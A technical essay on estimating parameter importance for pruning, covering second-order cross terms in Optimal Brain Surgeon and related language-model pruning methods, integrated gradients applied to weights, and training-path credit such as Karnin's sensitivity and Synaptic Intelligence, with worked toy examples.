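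Suppose two weights do nearly the same job. Both equal 1, the second derivative of the loss with respect to each is 1, and the cross term H₁₂ is 0.9. *Optimal Brain Damage*, which ignores this term, estimates that deleting either weight raises the loss by 0.5 and deleting both raises it by 1. With the cross term, deleting both raises the loss by 1.9, because deleting one makes the other more important. Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes w₁ and raises w₂ from 1 to 1.9 to compensate, so the loss rises by only 0.095.

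The last figure measures how replaceable a weight is. It differs from the removal effects discussed so far because the other weights have also changed. In the example, w₁ has a sizeable removal effect but is easy to replace, so the two measures could rank it quite differently.

Hassibi and Stork compared magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon on XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They trained a network with nine weights to zero error, then used each method to delete one weight. Each method removed a different weight. Only the network pruned with Optimal Brain Surgeon could still compute XOR, and retraining could not restore the other two. When they repeated the test from other starting weights, the other methods sometimes removed the correct weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time.

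They also pruned networks for three benchmark logic problems from 58 weights to 14, from 39 to 15 and from 39 to 4, with no loss of accuracy. But they compared these networks only with unpruned ones, so the results don't show how much the cross terms contributed. They offer stronger evidence in their finding that the Hessian was far from diagonal in every problem they had looked at, with many off-diagonal entries comparable in size to the diagonal ones, although those networks were tiny by present standards.

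### Cross terms from first-order scores

To compute the Hessian, Hassibi and Stork used an approximation that also clarifies what first-order scores leave out. If a network with one output F fits its training data closely and the loss is half the mean squared error, then

H_ij ≈ mean over examples of (∂F/∂w_i)(∂F/∂w_j)

Multiplying by the two weights turns the right-hand side into the mean of s_i s_j, where s_i = w_i ∂F/∂w_i is the first-order score of the output on one example. The estimated rise in the loss from removing the set S is then

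½ × mean over examples of (Σ s_i)²

Suppose two weights both score +1 on every example. Removing either raises the loss by ½, but removing both raises it by 2, because the errors reinforce each other. If one weight scores +1 wherever the other scores −1, removing both leaves the loss unchanged, because the errors cancel. If the signs agree on half the examples, removing both raises the loss by 1, the sum of the two individual increases.

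Cross terms therefore don't always require second derivatives. They can be estimated from the first-order scores of the output if those scores are kept separate for each example. Averaging each weight's scores into a single number loses this information. Even with the cross terms included, the estimate can be poor in practice. Molchanov and colleagues found this on large filters when they tested the square of the summed scores, which includes such cross products.

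The main obstacle is the amount of computation. For P examples and n weights, Hassibi and Stork's calculation takes a number of steps proportional to P·n², and the method repeats it after each deletion. The Hessian of a model with 3 billion weights would have 9 × 10¹⁸ entries. Later methods therefore restrict the Hessian to one layer or block at a time, or use coarser components. The idea of adjusting the surviving weights is still in use, and *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) applies it to compress large language models.

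### Choosing the whole set at once

A method that selects one weight at a time can miss sets of weights that are expendable only together. For example, if the loss is ½(w₁ − w₂)² and both weights are 10, removing either raises the loss by 50, but removing both leaves it at zero. If the remaining weights keep their values, a method that always deletes the weight whose removal raises the loss least will keep this pair until it has deleted every weight that raises the loss by less than 50. Optimal Brain Surgeon avoids this problem here because it lowers w₂ to zero as it deletes w₁, but it also selects each weight without accounting for which others will be deleted later.

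Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022), in *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, therefore select all the weights jointly. Let y_i be 1 if weight i goes and 0 if it stays. The task is to choose a fixed number of weights so as to minimise

½ ΣΣ y_i w_i H_ij w_j y_j

This is an integer quadratic program, and solving it exactly is infeasible for networks of a reasonable size. Yu and colleagues start with several random selections of weights to delete, favouring small weights, and keep the best selection. They then swap deleted weights for retained ones wherever a swap lowers the estimated loss by more than a small threshold. They adjust the surviving weights in a separate step at the end, so one can judge the selection on its own.

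The table gives the accuracy after deletion without any adjustment. WoodFisher, a descendant of Optimal Brain Surgeon, doesn't account for how one deletion affects another.

| Network and test images | Weights deleted | Magnitude | WoodFisher selection | Joint selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPNet, handwritten digits | 98% | 32.25% | 34.55% | 66.64% |
| CIFARNet, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 49.91% | 52.66% | 62.09% |
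| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 54.01% | 52.05% | 61.30% |
| MobileNet, ImageNet | 60% | 41.94% | 44.07% | 43.10% |

Joint selection helps most when nearly all the weights are deleted, as expected, since deleting more weights creates more pairs that can interact. At lower deletion rates the methods perform similarly. With half of MLPNet's weights deleted, all three score about 93.9%.

On MobileNet, which has about 6 million parameters, joint selection brought almost no benefit at any deletion rate. At 70% deletion, the full method reached 55.11% accuracy against WoodFisher's 29.36%, but the gain came from the adjustment step, since selecting by magnitude and then applying the same adjustment gave 55.51%. Adjustment doesn't always help, and on ResNet20 at 80% deletion it lowered the jointly selected network's accuracy from 61.30% to 51.28%. Cross terms are clearly real in these experiments, but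 approximating the joint problem more accurately doesn't reliably produce a better network.

### Rescoring after each removal

A simpler remedy is to delete one weight, compute the gradient again and only then choose the next. Suppose w_i has gone. The gradient of w_j is now about g_j − H_ij w_i, so its new score is

w_j g_j − w_i H_ij w_j

which contains the cross term, although nobody has computed a Hessian. More generally, a joint removal effect is exactly the sum of the single effects measured one after another, each with the earlier weights already gone. Rescoring estimates those effects one by one, so the remaining error comes only from each weight's own curvature and higher derivatives.

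In the series function, deleting w₁ reduces the score of w₂ from 1 to 0. The score of w₁ before its deletion and the new score of w₂ add up to 1, the true joint effect. In the smooth backup function, deleting w₁ raises the score of w₂ from 0 to 1, so the method keeps w₂, whereas a single ranking would have deleted both. Rescoring doesn't help with saturation, because the score is already wrong at the first step.

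*Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to input features, using integrated scores. It selects the top features, fixes them at their final values and scores the rest again. A fixed feature no longer varies, so its correlations with the others no longer affect the scores. The paper also analyzes redundant copies, where the output depends only on the largest of several features. A single round of scoring gives every copy the same score, so copies of one feature can fill the top of the list and crowd out other features. Pruning has the opposite problem, because each copy looks expendable and pruning from a single ranking deletes them all. A version of the method with one plain gradient per round instead of the integral was also competitive, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the repeated scoring, at least for inputs.

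Rescoring requires one gradient calculation per deletion. That is practical for a few hundred channels or attention heads but not for a billion weights, so in practice people delete weights in batches and rescore the rest after each batch. *Optimal Brain Damage* already did this, with retraining after each batch. This accounts for interactions between batches but not within a batch. Smaller batches miss fewer interactions but need more computation.

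### Cross terms in large language models

Many recent pruning methods for language models still leave out the cross terms. *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, derives its scores from the second-order expansion and then drops the off-diagonal terms. Several methods from 2026 include pairwise interactions, usually between components much larger than single weights.

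Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, consider the error at the output of one linear layer. Because the layer is linear, the squared error is exactly quadratic in the set of deleted channels, so there are no higher terms to neglect. Channel i multiplies its activation y_i by a vector of outgoing weights w_i, and the cross term for two channels is

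Q_ij = (w_i · w_j) × mean of y_i y_j

A positive Q_ij means the two errors reinforce each other, and a negative one means they partly cancel. Ignoring Q_ij is harmless only if the weight vectors are at right angles or the mean product of the activations is zero, and Xu and colleagues note that this rarely holds in modern language models. Their algorithm is a form of rescoring. Deleting channel i adds an error of Q_ii plus twice the sum of its cross terms with the channels already deleted. The calculation is exact for the layer's own output, but the effect on the final loss also depends on how later layers change the error.

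In *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) prune experts, which are parallel MLP blocks of which only a few process each token. Their method, HOPE, builds a table with one entry for each pair of experts. The entry is large if the two are often strongly active on the same token. They call methods that score each expert separately "first-order", although those methods don't use gradients. Setting the entries for pairs of different experts to zero makes HOPE delete the same experts as REAP, a leading first-order method in this sense, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of including those pairs.

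In GLM-4.5-Air, one of three models tested, the cross entries were on average 33% as large as the diagonal ones. On a benchmark of realistic programming tasks, at the high end of the tested deletion rates, HOPE beat REAP in every experiment, by 2.8 percentage points on average and 6.1 at most. Its advantage was smaller at lower rates and on simple recall of facts. Across all 54 combinations of model, calibration data and deletion rate, HOPE came first in 39%, more often than any other method. Its entries are products of sizes and can't be negative, so HOPE can detect experts whose errors might add up but not experts whose errors cancel.

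*CoCurve* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimates signed cross terms across a whole language model. Its components are attention heads and groups of MLP neurons, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 768 of them in total. The function f is the divergence between the next-word probabilities of the pruned and intact models. This divergence has its minimum, zero, at the intact model, so its gradient there is zero and so is every first-order score. The lowest-order information is therefore in the second derivatives.

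Gong and colleagues estimate the cross terms by removing each component once and recording how the model's output scores change at many positions in a text. The cross term of two components is the average product of the changes they cause, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. Hassibi and Stork's construction is the same, but uses gradients instead of measured changes. The estimate takes 768 removals, while testing every pair would take 294,528. The method then deletes components one at a time, using the cross terms to update the estimated damage from removing each remaining component. It repeats this with the cross terms scaled by different amounts and keeps the result that diverges least from the intact model on separate text.

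To isolate the gain from cross terms, Gong and colleagues compared selection with and without them, keeping the amounts removed from attention and from the MLPs fixed. Cross terms lowered perplexity (lower means the model predicts text better) by 0.4 when 20% of the parameters were removed and by 8.2 when 30% were removed. Average accuracy on 12 tasks rose by 1.2 and 1.1 percentage points, respectively.

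These gains are small compared with the damage from pruning. With 30% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct removed and no retraining, CoCurve's perplexity was 21.6, compared with 26.6 for LLM-Pruner, which uses gradient-based scores, and 6.4 for the intact model. CoCurve's average accuracy was 49.0%, versus 48.0% for LLM-Pruner and 65.2% before pruning. At 50% removal, CoCurve's perplexity of 956 was worse than LLM-Pruner's 865, though neither model was usable.

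Gong and colleagues also tested whether components that look unimportant alone can matter together. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 87 of the 768 components had strong cross terms even though removing any one of them alone did little damage. In five models, they removed components of this kind and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of components with weak cross terms, matched for individual damage, type and size. Removing the components with strong cross terms did more damage in 19 of 20 comparisons, by up to 23.7 percentage points. They measured individual damage by removing each component, not from gradients, so even a first-order score that perfectly predicted the damage from each individual removal would not have predicted the difference.

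## What do integrated gradients measure when applied to parameters?

The first-order score misjudges a saturated weight because it uses the slope at a single point. Integrated gradients average the slope along a path that ends at that point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method for scoring a network's inputs. Let x be an input, such as a photograph, and x′ a reference input, such as a black image. The score of entry i is

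(x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where F is the network's output. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from x′ to x, and the integral is the average gradient on the way. In practice one computes the gradient at 20 to 300 points and takes the mean.

Their example has the same shape as the saturation function. The network computes F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the input is 2 and the reference is 0. The gradient at 2 is 0, so input times gradient is again 0. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Its average is ½, so the integrated score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full rise in the output.

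To score parameters, one keeps the data fixed and moves the weights from a baseline b to their trained values w:

integrated score of w_i = (w_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(w − b))/∂w_i dα

With a baseline of zero, a weight's score is its trained value times its average gradient over a series of scaled-down networks, in which every scored weight is α times its trained value. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Discriminative Filters for Specific Degradations in Blind Super-Resolution*, used the formula to score the filters of networks that enlarge blurred or noisy images. Like Payne and colleagues, they object to earlier methods that vary the input instead of the parameters.

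### Completeness and cost sharing

Integrated scores add up to f(w) − f(b), a property known as completeness. On the straight path, each weight moves at the constant rate w_i − b_i, so by the chain rule f changes at the rate Σ (w_i − b_i) ∂f/∂w_i. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in f, and integrating each term separately gives the scores. Completeness still holds for a ReLU network, because f is continuous despite its kinks. It can also be used to check the computation, since the path needs more points if the computed scores don't add up to the difference in f.

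Economists have used the same formula since 1974 under the name Aumann–Shapley cost sharing. Suppose several towns share a water system, and F is the cost of meeting all their demands. The rule scales all the demands up from zero in the same proportion and charges each town its full demand times the average marginal cost of supplying it along the way. The charges add up to the total cost.

Other rules, such as Shapley–Shubik, also divide the total completely. Shapley–Shubik raises the variables to their final values one at a time, credits each with the resulting change in output, and averages over all possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the two rules can disagree, using the function min(x₁, x₂) with final values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁ because x₁ is smaller throughout the path, whereas Shapley–Shubik assigns ½ to each variable. Sundararajan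 and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

If the two variables are weights, however, we can check their scores against the effect of removing each one. Setting either weight to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0, so both removal effects are 1, but the second weight's integrated score is 0.

### Do the axioms lead to only one method?

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for their method from axioms. Besides completeness, the main axioms are that scores depend only on the function, not on how a program computes it; that a variable with no effect scores zero; and that the scores of a weighted sum of functions are the same weighted sum of the functions' scores. They claimed that only path methods, which integrate the gradient along some path from the baseline, satisfy all four. They also claimed that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores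 to two variables with the same values and interchangeable roles.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the first claim doesn't follow. The claim rests on a theorem from the cost-sharing literature, which assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share. Neural networks don't meet these assumptions, because their output can fall when an input rises and their scores can be negative. Without the assumptions, paths that double back also satisfy the axioms.

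Take f = w₁w₂ with final weights ½ and 1. A path could raise w₁ from 0 to 1, then raise w₂ from 0 to 1, and finally lower w₁ to ½. The first step leaves f at 0, the second gives w₂ a score of 1, and the third gives w₁ a score of −½. The scores add up to f = ½, but w₁ has a negative score even though f never falls when either weight rises. Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such paths with an extra axiom, which forbids negative scores if f never decreases on the way from the baseline. For a broad class of networks, adding this axiom leaves only methods that average over paths on which no weight reverses direction.

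That class still contains more than one method. Lundstrom and colleagues also report an earlier finding that other single paths satisfy the symmetry condition, though none is as simple as the straight line. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom, 2023) later gave four sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients among a class of methods. One set replaces symmetry with a stronger condition, symmetric monotonicity.

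For ranking parameters, the more important dispute is whether scores should be complete at all. *IGU-LoRA* presents completeness as part of what ensures that scores reflect each variable's contribution. But removal effects are not complete. They add up to 2 in the series function and 0 in the backup function, while the output is 1 in both. Any complete score must therefore differ from the removal effects in these functions, whichever path it uses.

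### Moving one parameter or all of them

What an integrated score measures depends on which parameters move. On a single-parameter path, only w_i moves from zero to its trained value, and the others keep their trained values throughout. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the score is then exactly

f(w) − f(w with w_i = 0)

which is the removal effect. In the network whose output is its single weight w = 0.8, with loss (1 − w)², the gradient goes from −2 at w = 0 to −0.4 at w = 0.8. Its average is −1.2, and 0.8 × −1.2 = −0.96, the true removal effect. The first-order score was only −0.32.

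The integral exactly equals the effect of removing the weight, but it is rarely useful because deleting the weight and running the network once gives the same value with less computation. Using fifty points on the path takes fifty backward passes and only approximates the integral. Taking the absolute value or square of the gradient at each point before averaging also breaks the equality, because it discards the signs.

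The practical attraction of integrated gradients lies in the joint path, on which all the scored parameters move together. Fifty backward passes then score a million weights, while removing each one separately would take a million forward passes. But the scores no longer equal the removal effects, and a quadratic function shows exactly how they differ. Let

f(w) = c + Σ a_i w_i + ½ ΣΣ w_i H_ij w_j

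where c, the a_i and the H_ij are constants. At the point αw, the gradient for w_i is a_i + α Σ_j H_ij w_j. The average of α from 0 to 1 is ½, so the integrated score with a zero baseline is

a_i w_i + ½ H_ii w_i² + ½ Σ_{j≠i} H_ij w_i w_j

The first two terms are w_i's own contribution, and the score includes them in full. The last term contains the interactions. Each pair of weights contributes H_ij w_i w_j to f, and the joint path gives half of this to each weight. The removal effect of w_i includes the whole amount, because removing either weight eliminates the interaction.

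The table shows how many times each kind of term in f is counted when we delete a set of weights and add up their scores.

| Term in f | Sum of first-order scores | Sum of integrated scores | True joint removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear term of a deleted weight | once | once | once |
| Curvature term of a deleted weight | twice | once | once |
| Interaction of two deleted weights | twice | once | once |
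| Interaction of a deleted and a retained weight | once | half | once |

Integrated scores are exact when all the weights are deleted. When only 1% are deleted, each deleted weight has about 99 retained partners for every deleted one. Most of its interactions are therefore with retained weights, the case in the last row, where the first-order score is right and the integrated score is half the true value. So for a small set of deletions and a quadratic f, the first-order score accounts for more of the interactions than the integrated score does, contrary to *IGU-LoRA*'s objection. The integrated score's advantage is that it handles each weight's own curvature correctly.

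### The toy functions on the joint path

In the series function w₁w₂, the gradient for each weight equals the other weight, which is α along the path and averages ½. In the backup function min(1, w₁ + w₂), the gradient is 1 until the weights add up to 1, halfway along the path, and 0 afterwards, so it also averages ½. The saturation function's gradient averages ½ for the same reason, but its single weight is 2, which doubles the score.

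| Toy function | Integrated scores on the joint path | True single removal effects | Sum of integrated scores | True effect of removing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series | ½ and ½ | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup | ½ and ½ | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Saturation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The saturation score is now correct. In the series and backup functions, the scores add up to the correct total, but neither weight's score matches the effect of removing it. Both functions also receive the same scores, although removing one weight breaks the series function and does no harm to the backup function, so an integrated score of ½ doesn't indicate whether a weight is indispensable or redundant.

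This can still make for a better ranking when one deletes several weights. Add a third, independent weight to each function, let all weights be 1, and delete the lowest-scoring ones without rescoring:

| Function | First-order scores | Integrated scores | Output lost after one deletion | Output lost after two deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁w₂ + 0.7w₃ | 1, 1, 0.7 | ½, ½, 0.7 | 0.7 by first-order, 1 by integrated | 1.7 by first-order, 1 by integrated |
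| min(1, w₁ + w₂) + 0.3w₃ | 0, 0, 0.3 | ½, ½, 0.3 | 0 by first-order, 0.3 by integrated | 1 by first-order, 0.3 by integrated |

The first-order ranking is better in both functions when one parameter is deleted, but the integrated ranking is better when two are deleted, because it removes both halves of the series pair and keeps one of the two backups. These functions are too small to predict which ranking works better in a real network, but they show that which ranking is better can depend on how many parameters one plans to delete.

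### Starting from zero

In some networks, a zero baseline makes the integral redundant. Consider a ReLU network with L layers and no biases. Multiplying all its weights by α multiplies the first layer's output by α, and ReLU preserves the factor. The second layer adds another factor of α, and so on, so

f(αw) = α^L f(w)

if f is the network's output. Mathematicians call such a function homogeneous of degree L. Its derivatives are homogeneous of degree L − 1, as *Robust Training of Neural Networks Using Scale Invariant Architectures* (2022) notes, so the gradient at αw is α^(L−1) times the gradient at w. The average of α^(L−1) from 0 to 1 is 1/L, and therefore

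integrated score = w_i ∂f/∂w_i ÷ L

Every weight's first-order score is divided by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. In the series function, for example, L = 2, so first-order scores of 1 and 1 become ½ and ½. Averaging gradients at fifty points in such a network takes fifty times as much computation as the first-order score and produces the same ranking. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) makes the corresponding argument for inputs. For homogeneous networks, a single forward and backward pass gives the exact integrated gradients from a zero input.

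Signed totals can't rank the layers of such a network either. The output is homogeneous of degree 1 in each layer's weights with the other layers held fixed, so by Euler's theorem the first-order scores in every layer add up to the same total, f(w).

Several common network features break the exact scaling. A bias in the last layer adds directly to the output and keeps its full score, while the weights' scores shrink by a factor of L. In w₁w₂ + b with all values equal to 1, the first-order scores are all 1, but the integrated scores are ½ for each weight and 1 for the bias. Connections that skip layers mix terms of different degrees, and the attention weights in a language model don't scale by a fixed power.

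Replacing the output with a loss changes the result in a more useful way. Suppose the network has one output F, not equal to zero, and the loss on an example is ℓ(F), with derivative ℓ′(F). The first-order score of the loss is ℓ′(F) × w_i ∂F/∂w_i. Substituting the scaling rule into the integral gives

integrated score of the loss = [ℓ(F) − ℓ(0)] ÷ (L × F) × w_i ∂F/∂w_i

Both scores multiply the same quantity by a factor common to all weights, so the ranking on any one example is the same, except that a difference in sign may reverse it. The rankings can differ when the scores are averaged over examples. An example that the network already gets right hardly affects the first-order average, but its ℓ(F) − ℓ(0) may be large. With the series function as the output and (1 − F)² as the loss, both first-order scores are 0 at the trained weights, while both integrated scores are −½. Integrated scores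 can therefore avoid the problem that made Le Cun and colleagues drop the first-order term. If the network has several outputs, their relative influence on the loss changes along the path, so the ranking can also change within a single example.

### Layers followed by normalisation

Normalisation layers divide activations by a measure of their spread. Halving all the weights of a layer that feeds directly into one halves both the activations and the number that divides them, so f stays the same. As defined for the ReLU network, f is homogeneous of degree 0 in that layer's weights. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Adaptive Optimization and Normalization* (2024) gives the example of a language model in which an attention head normalises its query and key vectors, which determine which tokens the head attends to. The loss then does not depend on the scale of the two weight matrices that produce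 these vectors.

A lemma in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* (2022) implies that the first-order scores in the layer add up to zero, because a small change in the weights' overall scale has no effect. It also implies that multiplying the weights by α multiplies the gradient by 1/α, so the gradient grows without limit as the weights approach zero.

Suppose one scores only this layer and leaves the other layers at their trained values. Starting the path at a small positive δ instead of zero gives each weight a score of

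w_i ∂f/∂w_i × ln(1/δ)

This grows without limit as δ approaches zero, unless the first-order score is zero. The scores in the layer still add up to zero for every δ, but deleting the whole layer usually changes f. Completeness fails because f is constant along the path except at the starting point, where it jumps.

Averaging over a finite number of points hides the problem. With N evenly spaced points from 1/N to 1, each score is the first-order score times 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/N, which is about 4.5 for 50 points and 5.2 for 100. The ranking within the layer stays the same, but comparisons with layers that have no normalisation depend on the number of points.

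If the other layers shrink too, the integrals may converge. Suppose every layer except the last feeds into normalisation, and the last has no biases. The output is then proportional to the last layer's weights, so scaling all the weights by α along the joint path also scales the output by α, which cancels the factor 1/α in the gradients. Each integrated score therefore equals the corresponding first-order score. The scores add up to zero in each normalised layer and to the entire output in the last layer.

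In practice, normalisation layers also contain a small constant ε to prevent division by zero. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) explains that for batch normalization the factor is 1/√(σ² + ε), where σ measures the spread of the activations and is proportional to the size of the weights. Near α = 0 the constant dominates, so the normalised output falls smoothly to zero and the integrals are finite. Completeness then holds in theory, but nearly all of the change happens on a very short part of the path. If f is the normalised output itself, σ = 1 at the trained weights and ε = 0.00001, the output reaches 99% of its final value by α = 0.022. Fifty evenly spaced points, starting at α = 0.02, recover only about 3% of the total change. An accurate estimate would need many more points close to zero, where the layer's activations are hundreds of times smaller than in the trained network.

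Exact scale invariance is an idealisation. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) lists biases, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and the last unnormalised layer among the features that break it. Approximate invariance may partly explain why Datta and colleagues found that signed scores nearly cancelled in every layer of their language models, but gradients that average close to zero at the end of training would have the same effect.

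### Other baselines

The baseline can instead be a working network. Xie and colleagues first trained a network to enlarge clean images, then fine-tuned it to handle blur and noise as well, and scored the filters using 100 points on the straight line between the two sets of weights. They wanted a baseline that lacks the function under study, still outputs an image with the right content, and lies close to the final network. Zero weights satisfy only the first condition, since a network whose weights are all zero can't produce an image.

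Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also work with image restoration in *Restoring without Forgetting*. Their baseline is a network trained only to reproduce its input. They train the target network briefly on a new task, then average gradients at 50 points on the line between the two networks' parameters. They select the highest-scoring layers first, then the highest-scoring filters within those layers.

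With such a baseline, the score measures a weight's part in the change from one network to the other. If fine-tuning leaves a weight unchanged, w_i − b_i is zero, so the weight scores zero even if both networks depend on it. This makes the score suitable for finding the filters that remove blur, but a poor guide to which weights one can delete. Xie and colleagues also take absolute values for each image before averaging, and subtract the scores for other kinds of damage, so their final scores don't add up to the difference in loss.

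Integrating along a straight line between two networks also assumes that the networks in between are meaningful, although neither training run visited them. This assumption is more plausible when the baseline is close to the target. An alternative is to integrate along the path that training took.

Another option is to average the scores over several baselines. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) studies this for input attributions, with baselines drawn from the path itself. It proves that averaging over evenly distributed baselines is the same as multiplying the gradient at each point by α, which reduces the influence of the region near the original baseline. The scores then add up to f at the end of the path minus the average of f along the path, so they no longer satisfy completeness in the usual sense.

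In a normalised layer, the factor α cancels the 1/α in the gradient, so the integral converges and equals the first-order score. In a bias-free ReLU network, the new score is the first-order score divided by L + 1 instead of L. In both cases, averaging gives the same ranking as the first-order score, which needs only a single gradient at the trained weights.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that complete scores can be useless for predicting how a model responds to a change in its input. They consider methods that, like integrated gradients, are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would have alone.

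A score that satisfies completeness can have the opposite sign from the effect of a small change in the input. Let f(x) = 0.75x² − x, with baseline 0 and input 1. Completeness requires x's score to be f(1) − f(0) = −0.25, which suggests that raising x lowers the output. But the slope at x = 1 is +0.5, so a small increase in x raises the output. The score is the net change in f from 0 to 1, over which f falls and then partly recovers, while the effect of a small change depends only on f near 1.

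The theorem extends this to any behaviour near the input. For any response to one feature in a neighbourhood of the input, and any score for that feature, there is a model with exactly that response and that score, because one can change the function outside the neighbourhood to produce the score. Across all such models, someone who sees only the score therefore can't do better than random guessing at deciding, for example, whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases.

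The proof assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include these altered functions. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition if their weights can take any values. In experiments on eight datasets, integrated gradients almost always performed close to chance at predicting local responses. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

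Neither assumption carries over easily to parameter scores. Removing a weight means setting it to zero, so the relevant neighbourhood includes that zero baseline. If the path changes only that weight, the integrated score equals the removal effect exactly.

The class of possible functions is also much narrower. Once the architecture and data are fixed, f is a particular function of the weights, and we can't freely change it far from the trained weights. In a bias-free ReLU network, the output at the trained weights determines the output along the whole path to zero. The integrated score is then the first-order score divided by L, so it determines the local slope exactly for any non-zero weight. Under the theorem, this would be impossible for a sufficiently rich class of functions.

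Even on the joint path, the series and backup functions have the same integrated scores but opposite removal effects, so the scores can't be used to distinguish them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then evaluating the model repeatedly to find out. For inputs, they estimate that detecting whether a model responds to small changes in ten features can take roughly 20,000 evaluations. Measuring the removal effect of one parameter takes only one extra forward pass per example.

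## What changes if the path is the training run?

The path can follow the weights through training instead of running in a straight line. The baseline is then the starting weights, f is the loss L, and each parameter's score, or credit, is its share of the fall in loss.

The credits add up to the total fall for the same reason that straight-path scores are complete. Training moves the weights in steps, so in practice a sum replaces the integral:

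credit of w_i ≈ −Σ (∂L/∂w_i at each step) × (change in w_i at that step)

A step adds to a weight's credit if it moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and subtracts from it if it moves the weight the other way. The method collects these products during training, so it can't score a finished network unless somebody recorded its training run.

### A run with two steps

Suppose the loss is (1 − w₁)² + (1 − w₂)², which is lowest when both weights are 1 and has no interaction between them. Training starts at w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0. With a learning rate of 0.25, each step of gradient descent halves each weight's distance from 1.

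| | w₁ | w₂ | Both weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 0.8 | 0 | loss 1.04 |
| Value after step 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | loss 0.26 |
| Value after step 2 | 0.95 | 0.75 | loss 0.065 |
| Exact credit for the fall in loss | 0.0375 | 0.9375 | 0.975 |
| Rise in loss if removed now | 0.9975 | 0.9375 | 1.935 |

The first weight gets 4% of the credit, although removing it after training would do slightly more damage than removing the second. The first weight started close to a good value, so training had little left to improve. Credit measures the effect of moving a weight from its starting value to its trained value, while removal measures the effect of setting it to zero.

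If the weights interact, their credit also depends on the order in which they are trained. Let the loss be (1 − w₁ − w₂)², with both weights starting at 0. Suppose we train w₁ alone to 0.5, which lowers the loss from 1 to 0.25, and then train w₂ alone to 0.5, which lowers the loss to 0. Then w₁ gets a credit of 0.75 and w₂ gets 0.25. Training them in the opposite order swaps the credits but produces the same network, so the final weights alone don't determine the ranking.

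### Karnin's pruning sensitivity

Karnin (1990), in *A simple procedure for pruning back-propagation trained neural networks*, used the training path to estimate removal effects. A textbook, *Neural Smithing* by Reed and Marks (1999), sets out the steps. The rise in error when a weight goes from its final value w_end to zero is −w_end times the average slope of the error between those two values. Measuring that slope directly would mean removing the weight. Karnin's method instead uses the average slope over the range that the weight covered in training, from w_start to w_end, which gives

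sensitivity = credit × w_end ÷ (w_end − w_start)

Karnin kept the running totals in "shadow arrays", then sorted the weights by sensitivity and pruned the lowest first. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, each change in a weight is −η times its gradient, so the credit is the sum of the squared changes divided by η. Reed and Marks warn that this shortcut fails with momentum, which mixes earlier gradients into each update. In that case, one has to multiply each gradient by the actual change in the weight.

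In the two-step run, the running totals are 0.05 for w₁ and 1.25 for w₂. Both are a third too high, because each step uses the slope at its start, where the loss is steepest. Multiplying by Karnin's factor gives sensitivities of 0.32 and 1.25. This narrows the gap, but w₁ still scores far below w₂, because the slope is much gentler between 0.8 and 0.95 than it is closer to zero.

The factor can also make the sensitivity misleading. It becomes very large if a weight ends near where it started. If a weight shrinks from 1 to 0.5 and the loss falls, the factor is −1 and the sensitivity is negative, which predicts that removing the weight would lower the loss further. That prediction is wrong if 0.5 is the best value.

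### Synaptic Intelligence

Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, wanted to know which parameters to protect, not which to delete. A network that learns a new task often overwrites what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Their method, usually shortened to SI, keeps a running total ω_i of each parameter's credit while the network learns a task. At the end of the task it computes

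Ω_i = ω_i ÷ (Δ_i² + ξ)

where Δ_i is the parameter's net movement during the task and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It adds this to the values from earlier tasks, stores the current weights as a reference and resets ω_i to zero. On the next task, the loss includes the penalty

c × Σ Ω_i (w_i − reference value of w_i)²

which holds important parameters near their old values. The constant c sets the strength of the protection.

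Dividing by Δ_i² corrects for the starting point. If a single parameter moves a distance Δ to the bottom of a quadratic loss with second derivative h, the loss falls by ½hΔ², so Ω is ½h wherever the parameter started. Ω therefore measures how much the loss rises for a given movement of the weight. To rank weights for deletion, one has to multiply Ω by the square of the trained weight, w², which gives Optimal Brain Damage's estimate of how much deleting the weight raises the loss.

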